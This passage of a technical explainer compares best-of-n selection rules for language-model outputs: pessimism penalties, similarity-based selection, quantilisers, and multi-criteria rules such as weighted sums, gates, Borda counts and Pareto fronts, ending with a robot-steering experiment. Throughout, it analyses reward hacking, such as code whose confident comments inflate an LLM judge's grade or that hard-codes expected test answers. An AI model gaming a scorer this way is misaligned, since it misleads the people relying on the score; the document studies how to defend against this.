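Accuracy depended on which features the predictor had to reproduce. With features from a randomly initialised network, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features more closely but gave lower final accuracy, 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with smaller predictors. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the features of unusual answers well, so it stops flagging them.

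The paper also proves that caution outperforms best-of-n in a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of the output, under conditions it describes as somewhat strong. The experimental evidence comes from one small generator, mainly with one small reward model, on tasks with a single right answer. A stronger reward model might make fewer errors for caution to correct, and these tests don't show how well caution would work on essays or images.

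### Similarity to the other candidates

An output can also count as typical if it resembles the other candidates. Minimum-Bayes-risk selection, an older method from speech recognition and translation, chooses the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) combines this with best-of-n, so that a candidate needs both a high score and some resemblance to the others.

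Suppose three of four answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average similarity to the other answers is 0.6 for each of the three and 0.2 for the fourth. If the rule adds b times this average to the score, the fourth answer wins only if its original score is more than 0.4b higher than the highest original score among the other three.

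Unlike caution, the similarity term requires no training, and it adjusts to each prompt because the other candidates define what is typical. It protects against rare exploits, which resemble few other candidates, but makes common exploits more likely to be selected. In Wahi's example where the most overrated output makes up half of all draws, the similarity term would add to that output's advantage.

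Yu and colleagues object that the computation grows with the square of n, which they consider impractical even for moderate n. With 512 candidates, there are 130,816 pairs to compare. Calling a language model for each pair would be prohibitive, but the number of pairs is much less of a problem if the system converts each candidate once into a list of numbers (an embedding), because comparing two embeddings takes very little time.

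### Two opposed results about best-of-n

Theoretical results differ on whether best-of-n needs a correction. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can fall well short of the best possible method even with the ideal n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen n it matches the best possible method up to a logarithmic factor. The two results do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

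Huang and colleagues want the highest average true quality. They measure the score's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the score and true quality over the generator's ordinary outputs. They compare best-of-n with an ideal distribution of outputs. The difficulty of matching that distribution depends on the coverage C, which is the ratio of an output's probability under the ideal distribution to its probability under the generator, averaged over the ideal distribution's outputs. A large C means that the generator rarely produces the outputs one wants.

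For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n loses at most

C/n + ε√n.

The term C/n is the loss from not finding good outputs, and it falls as n grows. The term ε√n is the loss from the score's errors. It grows with n because selection can make an output up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. The lower limit on the total loss for any method is of the order of ε√C, or about 0.03 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of n lets best-of-n reach this limit.

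The remedy subtracts a penalty from the average score, equal to β times the chi-squared divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's own. To compute this divergence, take the ratio of each output's probability after selection to its probability under the generator, then take half the average squared difference of that ratio from 1 over the generator's outputs. The divergence suits squared error because, by a standard inequality, the average error after selection is at most √C × ε, where C is now the coverage of the selected distribution. C equals 1 plus twice the divergence, so the penalty directly holds down this bound. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), so with 100 candidates the bound is about seven times ε, and it keeps growing with n.

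The resulting procedure, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw the candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off t at which the average of max(0, score − t) over the candidates equals β.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds t. Return the first one accepted.

For the five scores in the earlier soft best-of-n example (1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2), β = 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.73. The top three candidates then have relative chances of 53%, 33% and 13%, and the other two cannot be selected. Above the cut-off, the weights grow linearly with the score, not exponentially as in soft best-of-n. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than about 11 times as likely as it is under the generator, however many candidates the system draws.

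This procedure is pessimistic about the selection as a whole and does not estimate which individual scores are doubtful. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes it too conservative, because it holds back every unusual output equally.

Sriraman and Block start from the win rate against the generator. They measure the score's error as the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that it puts in the wrong order, counting a tie in only one of the two rankings as half an error. They point out that developers train most reward models on comparisons, so it is doubtful that a true numerical reward exists.

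The choice between maximizing win rate and maximizing average quality matters most when a few rare outputs are far better than the rest. Suppose an output at the 95th percentile of quality is worth 0.1 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 1.0. Moving from the first to the second raises the win rate by only 5 points but makes average quality ten times higher. Someone who cares about the win rate can therefore stop at about 20 candidates, while someone who cares about average quality needs around a thousand, which makes it more likely that the score will overrate a bad candidate and select it. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare outputs of this kind, which hardly affect the win rate.

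| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true quality | Win rate against the generator |
| Error of the score | Mean squared difference from true quality | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can be far from optimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Remedy for decline at large n | Chi-squared penalty | Random pick from the top 1/M |

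Ordering error and squared error can differ greatly. A score that is exactly ten times true quality has a large squared error but makes no ordering errors, so it does no harm in best-of-n. When most outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors in the score can put many of them in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small share of wrongly ordered pairs does not guarantee good average quality, so their result gives no assurance to someone for whom one terrible output outweighs many slightly better ones.

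When every answer is either right or wrong, the disagreement disappears. The ideal distribution then keeps only the generator's right answers and makes each of them more likely by the same factor. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal in this case.

That probably explains Huang and colleagues' mixed results, since all their main tests had right and wrong answers. They compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the generator and four reward models ranging from 1.4 billion parameters (OASST) to 7 billion. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. On GSM8K with OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward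 model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% compared with 12.4%. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because they chose the best β but kept n fixed at 8,192.

Sriraman and Block agree that quality can fall when n is too large. Their remedy penalises a selection rule only for making outputs more than M times as likely as they are under the generator. The resulting rule is a quantiliser that keeps the top 1/M of outputs, which in practice means picking at random from the top n/M of n candidates. With M = 20, this is best-of-20 at n = 20, a random pick from the top 10 at n = 200, and a random pick from the top 100 at n = 2,000. Adding candidates makes the estimate of the 95th percentile more precise but doesn't make the selection stricter.

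These methods therefore improve quality only slightly. They protect someone who sets n too high, but M still has to suit the score. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this protection is unnecessary.

Neither remedy guarantees that adding candidates will never lower quality. The theorems limit the loss to an amount that does not grow with n, but Huang and colleagues note that quality may still fall towards that limit if it starts out better. Sriraman and Block's limit is also weaker when the win rate is measured against another system, because it then grows with the largest ratio, over all outputs, of that system's probability to the generator's. That ratio could be enormous for long texts from a much stronger model.

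### When the unusual output is better

In the opening example, the pessimistic rule rightly rejects the candidate with a score of 9 and an uncertainty of 4. Under the same assumptions about quality, however, that candidate is the better of the two about one time in four. The rule therefore sometimes rejects the better candidate, but it less often selects one that turns out to be poor despite a high score.

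The losses are largest when right answers are unusual. Suppose a generator solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts and makes the same tempting mistake in 60%. A set of 64 candidates contains a right answer 73% of the time, and selecting by a good score could find it. Selecting strongly for similarity would return the common mistake almost every time. If the generator were right in 60% of attempts instead, the same method would nearly always return a right answer. Typicality is therefore a good guide on problems the generator usually solves, but people often draw many candidates because the generator usually fails.

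In the tests of caution, the penalty alone did best on the two sets where accuracy was lowest, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the predictor had learned the reward model's typical features for ordinary answers, and those features may reflect format and style more than the answer itself. A correct solution in a familiar style would then receive little penalty, even if few other candidates reached the same result.

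A limit on how much more likely any output can become has a similar drawback. If one output in 10,000 is a brilliant solution, a rule with M = 20 returns it at most 0.2% of the time, even with a perfect score and unlimited candidates. Such a rule holds back the rare outputs that someone searching for a new molecule or an original image wants. Where a better check exists, such as a laboratory test or an expert's opinion, it makes more sense to use it on candidates with high but uncertain scores than to discard those candidates.

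To check whether a penalty removes exploits or good work, an operator can select from the same candidate sets with and without it, then grade both winners wherever the two choices differ. If they differ on 60 of 200 prompts, that takes 120 grades, and a convincing gap is again about 8 points if the grades vary as much as in the earlier comparison of settings for n. The results are more informative when split between prompts the generator usually gets right and prompts it usually gets wrong, because a penalty that helps on the first group can hurt on the second.

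## Rules for choosing when there are several criteria

The rules so far rank candidates by one score, or by several estimates of the same thing. But users often want several things, such as a program that works and is secure. Each criterion has its own score, and since best-of-n returns only one candidate, the operator needs a rule for choosing a candidate based on all the scores.

Suppose a model writes four candidate programs. Each gets three scores between 0 and 1: the share of tests it passes, a safety score from a security scanner, and a grade from a language-model judge. Suppose also that the judge is easier to game than the tests or the scanner, for example by adding confident comments to the code.

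| Candidate | Tests | Safety | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

D is best on tests, C on safety and B on the judge's grade. A is not best on any of these, but each of the four, including A, wins under at least one commonly used rule.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (highest average) | B | 0.717, ahead of A with 0.700 |
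| Product of the scores | A | 0.336, ahead of B with 0.330 |
| Minimum (best weakest score) | C | 0.62, ahead of A with 0.60 |
| Priority order, tests first | D | 0.95 on tests |
| Gates of 0.65 on tests and safety, then the judge | C | Only A and C pass, and C has the higher grade |
| Borda points (from ranks) | C | 6 points, against 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for D |

### Sums, products and minimums

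A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It assumes that people would trade one criterion for another at a fixed rate, however high or low the scores already are. With equal weights, B beats A because its lead of 0.40 on the judge's grade outweighs its deficits of 0.20 on tests and 0.15 on safety.

The rate depends on the units. If the test score were a percentage and the others stayed between 0 and 1, "equal" weights would choose D, because safety and the judge's grade would hardly count. One remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the lowest score in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. But this also changes the choice, putting A first with a total of 1.72, ahead of B with 1.60. Adding the same constant to every candidate's score on a criterion does not change how a weighted sum ranks them.

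Ranking by product depends on where each score's zero point is, but not on its units. Turning the test score into a percentage multiplies every candidate's product by 100 and leaves the order unchanged. If all twelve scores were 1 higher, however, B would win instead of A. Reward model scores include an arbitrary constant, so a product of raw rewards is meaningless, and negative rewards make the problem worse.

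The minimum rule ranks each candidate by its lowest score and ignores its other scores. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose among eight candidate replies in emotional-support conversations and price negotiations. One score measures progress on the task, and the second measures how well the reply treats the other person. Several candidates often share the same minimum, so *MINT* breaks ties by the sum of the two scores.

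Tu and colleagues also point out that the average, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means. For three scores a, b and c, the formula is

M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ + cᵖ)/3)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the minimum. The lower p is, the more a weak score counts. In the example, B wins when p is above about 0.2, A wins when p is between about −5.4 and 0.2, and C wins below that.

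Choosing by the minimum score makes sense only if equal scores mean equally good results on every criterion. Suppose the judge were stricter and graded every program 0.2 lower. It would rank the programs the same, but the minimum rule would select B, the program with the suspicious grade, instead of C, because the judge's grade would now be the lowest score for both A and C. Converting scores to percentiles among the generator's ordinary outputs gives a common scale, but it doesn't make equal percentiles equally acceptable, since even the median output may be unsafe.

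These rules also correspond to different assumptions about how failures overlap. Suppose each score is the probability that a user would find the program good in that respect. If the three judgements are independent, the probability that the program is good in all three respects is the product of the scores. If failures overlap as much as possible, it is the minimum. If they never overlap, it is the sum of the scores minus 2 (or zero, if that is negative), which gives the same winner as equal weights here. For A, the three probabilities are 34%, 60% and 10%.

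### Transforming rewards before adding them

Raw scores from reward models need some treatment before a rule can combine them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose the following for each candidate:

1. For each criterion, choose a reference reward for the prompt, such as the median reward of the generator's own outputs, and subtract it from the candidate's reward.
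2. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to the difference x. The result is the probability that people prefer the candidate to an output with the reference reward.
3. Take the logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms across the criteria. The candidate with the highest total wins.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks candidates by the product of those probabilities. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given output, that product is the probability that the candidate beats the reference on all of them. In Wang and colleagues' example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two criteria, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Measured from the reference, each answer's raw rewards add up to 4.39, so a plain sum ties them. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum ranks the first answer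 well above the second.

The transformation also shrinks gains in rewards that are already very high. Going from a 99% chance of beating the reference to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the raw reward but only 0.009 to the logarithm of that chance. A reward that starts at the reference can gain at most log 2, or 0.69, after the transformation, however far it rises. Below the reference, lost points count almost in full, so a reward 3 points below it contributes −3.05.

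The choice of reference acts as a weight. If the reference for one criterion is low, most candidates are already good enough on it, and the other criteria determine the winner. Subtracting the reference alone would not change the winner, and without that subtraction the sigmoid would flatten the rewards at an arbitrary point. With only one criterion, even the full transformation would not change the winner.

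### Priority orders and gates

A priority order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks candidates by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. The criteria therefore need no common units, but even the smallest lead on the first outweighs any loss on the others. If tests come first, D wins despite its safety score of 0.30, and it would still win if it led on tests by only 0.001.

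Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, add a tolerance to the rule, so that scores differing by less than the tolerance count as tied. They suggest a value between 0.01 and 0.05 for scores from 0 to 1. The tolerance keeps small differences caused by noise in the first score from deciding the choice, although D would still win here.

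Comparing candidates two at a time with a tolerance can lead in a circle. A tolerance of 0.3 is much wider than suggested, but it shows the problem in this small example. A ties with D on tests and beats it on safety. B ties with A on both and beats it on the judge's grade. But D beats B on tests. Filtering the whole set one criterion at a time avoids the circle. The first step keeps every candidate within the tolerance of the best test score, the second does the same with safety among those that remain, and so on. That leaves A and C, and A wins the tie on its test score.

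A formula meant to prioritize some criteria over others can reverse that priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to propose research ideas, checks each idea against nine criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore gets 5 points, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary criteria gets 7. The formula is intended to encourage progress early in training, and it would be a bad rule for selecting among finished ideas. Multiplying the number of primary criteria met by five and adding the number of secondary criteria met would give the intended order.

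A gate sets a minimum on one criterion. An operator who uses one assumes that nothing can make up for falling below the minimum and that going above it has no benefit. The result depends on where the operator sets the minimum. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.65 for tests, only A would pass both gates.

Sometimes no candidate passes every gate. If a fifth of all candidates pass each of three gates, independently, only 0.8% pass all three, and a set of 64 contains at least one that does about 40% of the time. *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives a rule for this case when choosing motor controller settings. The rule first discards settings that exceed the limits on overshoot or oscillation. If none are left, it brings them all back and chooses the one closest to the best value on every criterion, after rescaling each criterion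 within the set. With a safety gate, this fallback could return a candidate that failed the gate, so it would be better to draw more candidates or return nothing.

### Ranks and random orders

Borda points depend only on ranks. On each criterion, a candidate gets one point for every other candidate it beats, and the highest total wins. C gets 1 point for tests, 3 for safety and 2 for the judge's grade. The criteria don't need a common unit, but one place in the ranking always counts the same, whether the difference in scores is 0.02 or 0.40.

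The result also depends on which other candidates are in the set. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) mentions that Borda fails independence from clones, meaning that near-copies of a candidate can change the winner. If the set also contained two near-copies of A, each slightly worse on every criterion, A would have 11 points and C only 10. Generators often produce near-copies, so a common type of answer can win because it beats many slightly worse versions of itself. Ranking each candidate against a fixed pool of ordinary outputs instead of against the other candidates prevents this.

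Lexicase selection applies the criteria in a priority order that it reshuffles for every choice. It keeps only the candidates that are best on the first criterion, then only the best of those on the second, and so on. In the example, whichever criterion comes first decides the winner, so B, C and D each win a third of the time and A never wins. The method tends to choose candidates from the corners of the Pareto front, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*.

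Lexicase selection has been used to build a varied collection of models for people with different preferences, with each recorded preference as a criterion. Each criterion is then pass or fail, so ties are common and later criteria often affect the choice. Lexicase is a poor choice for a single user who wants one balanced answer.

### The Pareto front

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front contains every candidate that no other dominates. In the example, all four programs are on the front, so removing dominated candidates doesn't narrow the choice.

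As the number of criteria grows, more candidates tend to fall on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every criterion. With two independent criteria and no ties, the candidate ranked k-th on the first criterion is on the front only if it has the highest second score among the top k, which has probability 1/k. The expected size of the front for n candidates is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or 5.2 for 100 candidates. With three independent criteria, the same argument gives 14.3 for 100 candidates.

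Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the usual approximation for the average size of the Pareto front with n candidates and d independent criteria, (log n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)!. It holds for very large n and is too low for 100 candidates, where it gives 4.6 for two criteria and 10.6 for three. They also study how many criteria it takes before almost no candidate is dominated by another. For 100 candidates that number is about 13, at which point only about one candidate on average is dominated. Real criteria are rarely independent, and the front is smaller if they tend to agree and larger if they conflict.

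A large front can be useful to someone who wants to see several options. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that selects claims from medical evidence for clinicians. In its example, one claim closely fits the patient's case but has weaker evidence, while another is less specific but methodologically stronger. Both average 0.65 across three scores, and the system can show both. Best-of-n returns only one candidate, so it needs another rule to choose from the front.

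The front may also contain candidates that no weights would select. A fifth program, E, that scored 0.65 on everything would be one example. No other program would dominate it, and it would win under both the minimum and the gates. But a mix of 70% of A's scores and 30% of B's gives 0.74 on tests, 0.655 on safety and 0.72 on the judge's grade, which is better than E on all three. The mix's weighted average always lies between A's and B's, so A or B must have a higher weighted average than E, whatever the weights.

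Mathematicians call such a front non-convex because E lies in a dent between the other candidates. Linear programming can show whether a candidate lies in such a dent. *Automatic discovery of optimal meta-solvers for time-dependent nonlinear PDEs* (2025) uses this kind of test for numerical equation solvers. The test looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and under which the chosen solver does at least as well as every other solver on the front. If no such weights exist, no weighted sum will select that solver.

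A weighted minimum can select any candidate on the front, as long as all scores are positive. Dividing every score by E's score on the same criterion selects E, because E then has 1 on everything and any candidate that does not dominate E falls below 1 on at least one criterion. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) plans routes with the equivalent rule for costs, minimising the largest weighted cost. That problem has so many possible routes that no known method solves every large case quickly (it is NP-hard), but applying the rule to n scored candidates takes only one pass through the list.

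### How much one inflated score can gain

Suppose B's program deserves a grade of 0.50, but its comments mislead the judge into giving it 1.00. With the correct grade, A and C would both dominate B. The next table shows how high the inflated grade must be for B to win under each rule, if the other scores stay the same.

| Rule | Grade B needs to win |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | above 0.95 |
| Product | above 1.02, which this scale rules out |
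| Minimum, Borda points, gates, or tests first | no grade is high enough |
| Lexicase | above 0.62, and then B wins a third of the time |

In a weighted sum, overstating one score raises a candidate's total by the weight times the overstatement, so only the score's range limits the gain. With three equally weighted criteria, a judge that scores from 0 to 1 can add at most 0.33 to the average, but a reward model with no upper limit can add any amount. In a product, raising the judge's score from 0.50 to 1.00 doubles the result, and raising it from 0.05 to 1.00 multiplies the result by twenty, so overstatement helps the candidates that the judge should have graded lowest by the largest factor.

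Ranks limit how much a candidate can gain by gaming one criterion, because it can at most beat all the others on that criterion. Suppose there are 100 candidates and three independent criteria, and an exploit gets the top grade from the judge but is otherwise an ordinary output. It wins the Borda count only about 7% of the time, since it usually needs to be around the 80th percentile or higher on the other two criteria. But ranks can also magnify small errors. If half of the candidates have grades within 0.02 of each other, inflating one of those grades by 0.02 can move that candidate up 50 places.

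When candidates are ranked by their lowest score, inflating one score can raise a candidate only as far as its next-lowest score, so B cannot get above 0.55. But A is weak only on the judge's grade, so inflating that grade from 0.60 to 0.63 is enough for A to beat C.

Gates also stop B, because it fails both. But the judge's score alone determines the choice among the candidates that pass, and again inflating A's score by only 0.03 is enough for it to beat C. Gates still reduce the risk because they leave fewer candidates to choose from. Suppose that 1% of candidates exploit the judge, that a quarter of all candidates pass the gates, and that exploits pass at the same rate as other candidates. A set of 64 then contains an exploit 47% of the time, but it contains one that passes the gates only about 15% of the time, which is roughly the chance of finding an exploit in a set of 16 without gates.

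Inflating a gated score beyond the threshold does not improve a candidate's chance of being selected. In a priority order, the candidate with the highest score on the first criterion wins, even if that score is inflated. D may have scored 0.95 on the tests because its program contains the expected answers, and if tests come first, D is selected regardless of its other scores.

It therefore makes sense to base the final choice on the most trustworthy score and to use a gameable score only as a gate. With gates of 0.65 on safety and 0.55 on the judge's grade, A is chosen because it has the highest test score among the candidates that pass. This arrangement would be wrong if the tests were easier to game than the judge's grade.

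A Pareto filter gives no protection of this kind. A candidate that is strictly best on one criterion is never dominated, however bad it is otherwise. Doyle-Finch and Freitas note that a very small predictive model with a large error can likewise stay on the front although no user would accept it. Apart from ties, the front includes every candidate that ordinary best-of-n would have chosen on a single criterion, so it keeps the most successful exploits of each one. In the example, B stays on the front with any grade above 0.62. Farias, Brito and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Multi-Objective Selection*, rank candidates by how many others beat them on every criterion, but this doesn't help either, because no candidate beats the exploit on the criterion it inflates.

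All these limits assume that only one score is wrong. If the same language model grades correctness, safety and style, a confident tone may inflate all three grades, and a response that exploits this will then pass every gate and have a high minimum score. As with ensembles, using several scores protects against gaming only to the extent that their errors differ.

### In favour of weights

Researchers in this area often criticize weighting the criteria. Doyle-Finch and Freitas call the weights largely arbitrary, since it is hard to justify 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 0.67 and 0.33. Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018), in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, object that someone has to find the weights beforehand by trial and error, and that weighting cannot reach some of the best trade-offs.

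Every rule that picks one candidate makes trade-offs, and weights at least make them explicit. An operator can ask users how much of the judge's grade they would give up for another 0.10 on safety, and set the weights accordingly. The gates in the example imply that raising safety from 0.64 to 0.65 can be worth any loss in the judge's grade, while raising it from 0.65 to 1.00 is worth nothing. Few people would agree with that if asked directly. Farias and colleagues think weights are suitable when the importance of each criterion is known, or when several criteria are costs in the same currency. They suggest adding up those criteria first and leaving the others separate.

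A weighted sum also uses every score. The minimum ranks C above A because C's weakest score is 0.02 higher than A's, and it does not count A's lead of 0.10 on tests. If the score that sets the minimum is noisy, a difference of 0.02 is a poor reason to give up that lead.

A weighted average also reduces noise. If three scores each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.058. The minimum tends to pick out whichever score happens to be too low. A program whose true score is 0.70 on everything has an expected minimum of about 0.62, because any of its three scores may come out low. A program with true scores of 0.65, 0.90 and 0.90 has an expected minimum of about 0.65, because usually only the first matters. On average, noise therefore gives the second program the higher minimum, although the rule is meant to favour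 the program whose true minimum is higher.

Being unable to reach E matters only to users who value balance for its own sake, because E is not the best choice for anyone who would trade the criteria at fixed rates. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the case of other users with two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. Most people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, but a majority also prefer a random mixture of the two to either policy alone, because it does acceptably on both criteria. They prove that in some cases no weighting of the criteria reproduces the best choice, even with random mixtures.

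Their alternative is to define a set of acceptable scores, which can combine minimums with weights. One such set requires at least 0.3 on both comfort and speed and a total of at least 0.9. A similar rule for the four programs would require at least 0.60 on every criterion and then choose the highest total. A and C pass, and A has the higher total. This seems a sensible default when one score is easy to game, because the minimums exclude candidates that are weak elsewhere and the total still uses all the remaining candidates' scores. The judge's grade should still have a limited range or a small weight, since inflating it enough could decide the choice between A and C.

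### Making a higher score mean an improvement

Hospital ratings have a similar problem, because they turn many measures into a few numbers that hospitals then try to raise. In 2003, for example, the healthcare provider Pacificare rewarded hospitals for performing certain procedures, and several measures outside the scheme got worse. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, ask how to design published scores so that raising them improves the underlying measures. They distinguish two requirements:

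- **Improvement:** if one option is at least as good as another on every published score, it is at least as good on every underlying measure.
- **Optimality:** any option on the Pareto front of the published scores is also on the Pareto front of the underlying measures.

Any weighted sum satisfies optimality as long as every weight is positive, because an option that dominates another always has a higher sum. In best-of-n, the winner is therefore never a candidate that another one dominates, whatever positive weights the operator chooses. A weight of zero removes this guarantee, because the winner may then tie with a candidate that is better on the ignored criterion.

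Improvement is much harder, and a single number usually can't provide it. Going from A to B raises the average from 0.700 to 0.717 but lowers the scores for both tests and safety. Any other formula would have the same problem, because A and B are each better at something. Moving to whichever gets the higher number makes something worse, and if they get the same number, the requirement fails in both directions.

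The number of scores a rating needs depends on how the measures move together. If death rates from pneumonia and COVID-19 always rise and fall together, publishing either one is enough. If hospitals can reduce pneumonia deaths only by overusing antibiotics, the rating must show both deaths and antibiotic use, even though either could be worked out from the other. When the measures can vary freely, Kabra and colleagues prove that a rating made of weighted sums needs as many scores as there are measures.

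They also give an example with four measures in which the sum of the first and third always equals the sum of the second and fourth. Any three of the measures determine the fourth, but the rating still needs four scores to guarantee that no score falls when a hospital improves on every measure. Without that guarantee, three weighted sums are enough, but some of their weights are negative, which would be hard to explain to a hospital.

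Best-of-n can satisfy a weaker version of the improvement requirement because it doesn't have to rank every pair of candidates. The operator draws one ordinary output as a baseline, discards every candidate that scores lower than the baseline on any criterion, and uses weights to choose among the rest. If none are left, the user gets the baseline. With three independent criteria, about one candidate in eight passes on average, and fewer pass if the criteria conflict. If A is the baseline in the example, B, C and D all fail and the user gets A.

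The winner is then never worse than the baseline on any score, though it may still be worse in true quality. Kabra and colleagues assume that the underlying measures are correct. If comments in a program can mislead the judge, a higher grade may not mean a better program, and a candidate that matches the baseline on tests and safety can still win because its comments inflated its grade.

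## How multi-criteria rules have performed in tests

The fairest way to compare two selection rules is to apply both to the same candidates with the same scores. Published experiments rarely do this. Most also change the scorers or how the candidates are generated, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in results comes from the rule.

### Safety and progress in a simulated robot

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a weighted sum of two criteria on robot actions. Their generator was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The arm had to handle objects without breaking safety constraints, such as keeping clear of obstacles and simulated human hands. The system repeated these steps until the robot finished the task or reached 200 control steps:

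1. π0.5 proposes n short sequences of movements.
2. A physics simulator predicts what each sequence would do over the next five control steps.
3. Each prediction gets a safety score between −1 and 0 and a progress score between −1 and 1, and the two count equally.
4. The robot carries out five steps of the highest-scoring sequence.

Under the paper's formulas, breaking one constraint for one step lowers the safety score by 0.2, while a new grasp raises the progress score by 0.4. With equal weights, a movement that grasps the object but touches an obstacle for one step can therefore score higher than a movement that does neither.

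The test covered 60 cases (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty), with ten attempts at each case and up to 75 candidates per decision. Khattar and colleagues added errors only to the simulator that did the scoring. In one condition, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. An attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

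| Selection | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| n = 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| n = 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| n = 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| n = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across the three kinds of error, safe completion averaged 47.0% and violations averaged 9.1%, so selection with a faulty scorer did no harm overall. It kept about half of the gain in safe completion that an accurate scorer would have given, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations. Each row is based on 600 attempts and has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the rise in safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% could be partly chance.

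Khattar and colleagues picked out the cases with sharp declines in the paper after seeing the results. Safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75 in the hardest tasks near human hands, when the arm was too strong in the scoring simulator. Safe completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75 when the task was handing over a soda can and positions were noisy. Violations rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50 when the task was placing a banana and the arm was too weak.

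The winner's curse applies to these examples too, because the steepest of many noisy declines usually looks steeper than it is. The soda and banana figures are based on ten attempts each. The first decline, of 12 percentage points, is based on 50 attempts per data point and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With 18 attempts per case instead of ten, safe completion in those tasks still fell from 77% to 64%, but the larger set seems to include the original attempts. A similar decline in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened with the added attempts.

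Not every decline is reward hacking, because in the tasks near human hands the average predicted score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75. Placing a frying pan with noisy positions is a clearer case of reward hacking. Between n = 5 and n = 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the faulty scorer, but always did with the accurate one.

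### Unsafe actions that a gate cannot stop

A system of this kind can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. In an accepted unsafe choice, the scorer predicts the violation, but the progress score outweighs the penalty. In a missed unsafe choice, the scorer wrongly predicts that the movement is safe. Accepted unsafe choices result from the weights, so they can occur even with an accurate scorer. A gate that discards every candidate with a predicted violation prevents all accepted unsafe choices.

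The same gate does not prevent missed choices. Suppose the weighted sum selects a movement that the scorer wrongly rates as safe. Its safety score is 0, the highest possible. No other candidate with that score can have more predicted progress, because the weighted sum would have selected it instead. Applying the gate first and then ranking by progress would therefore select the same movement.

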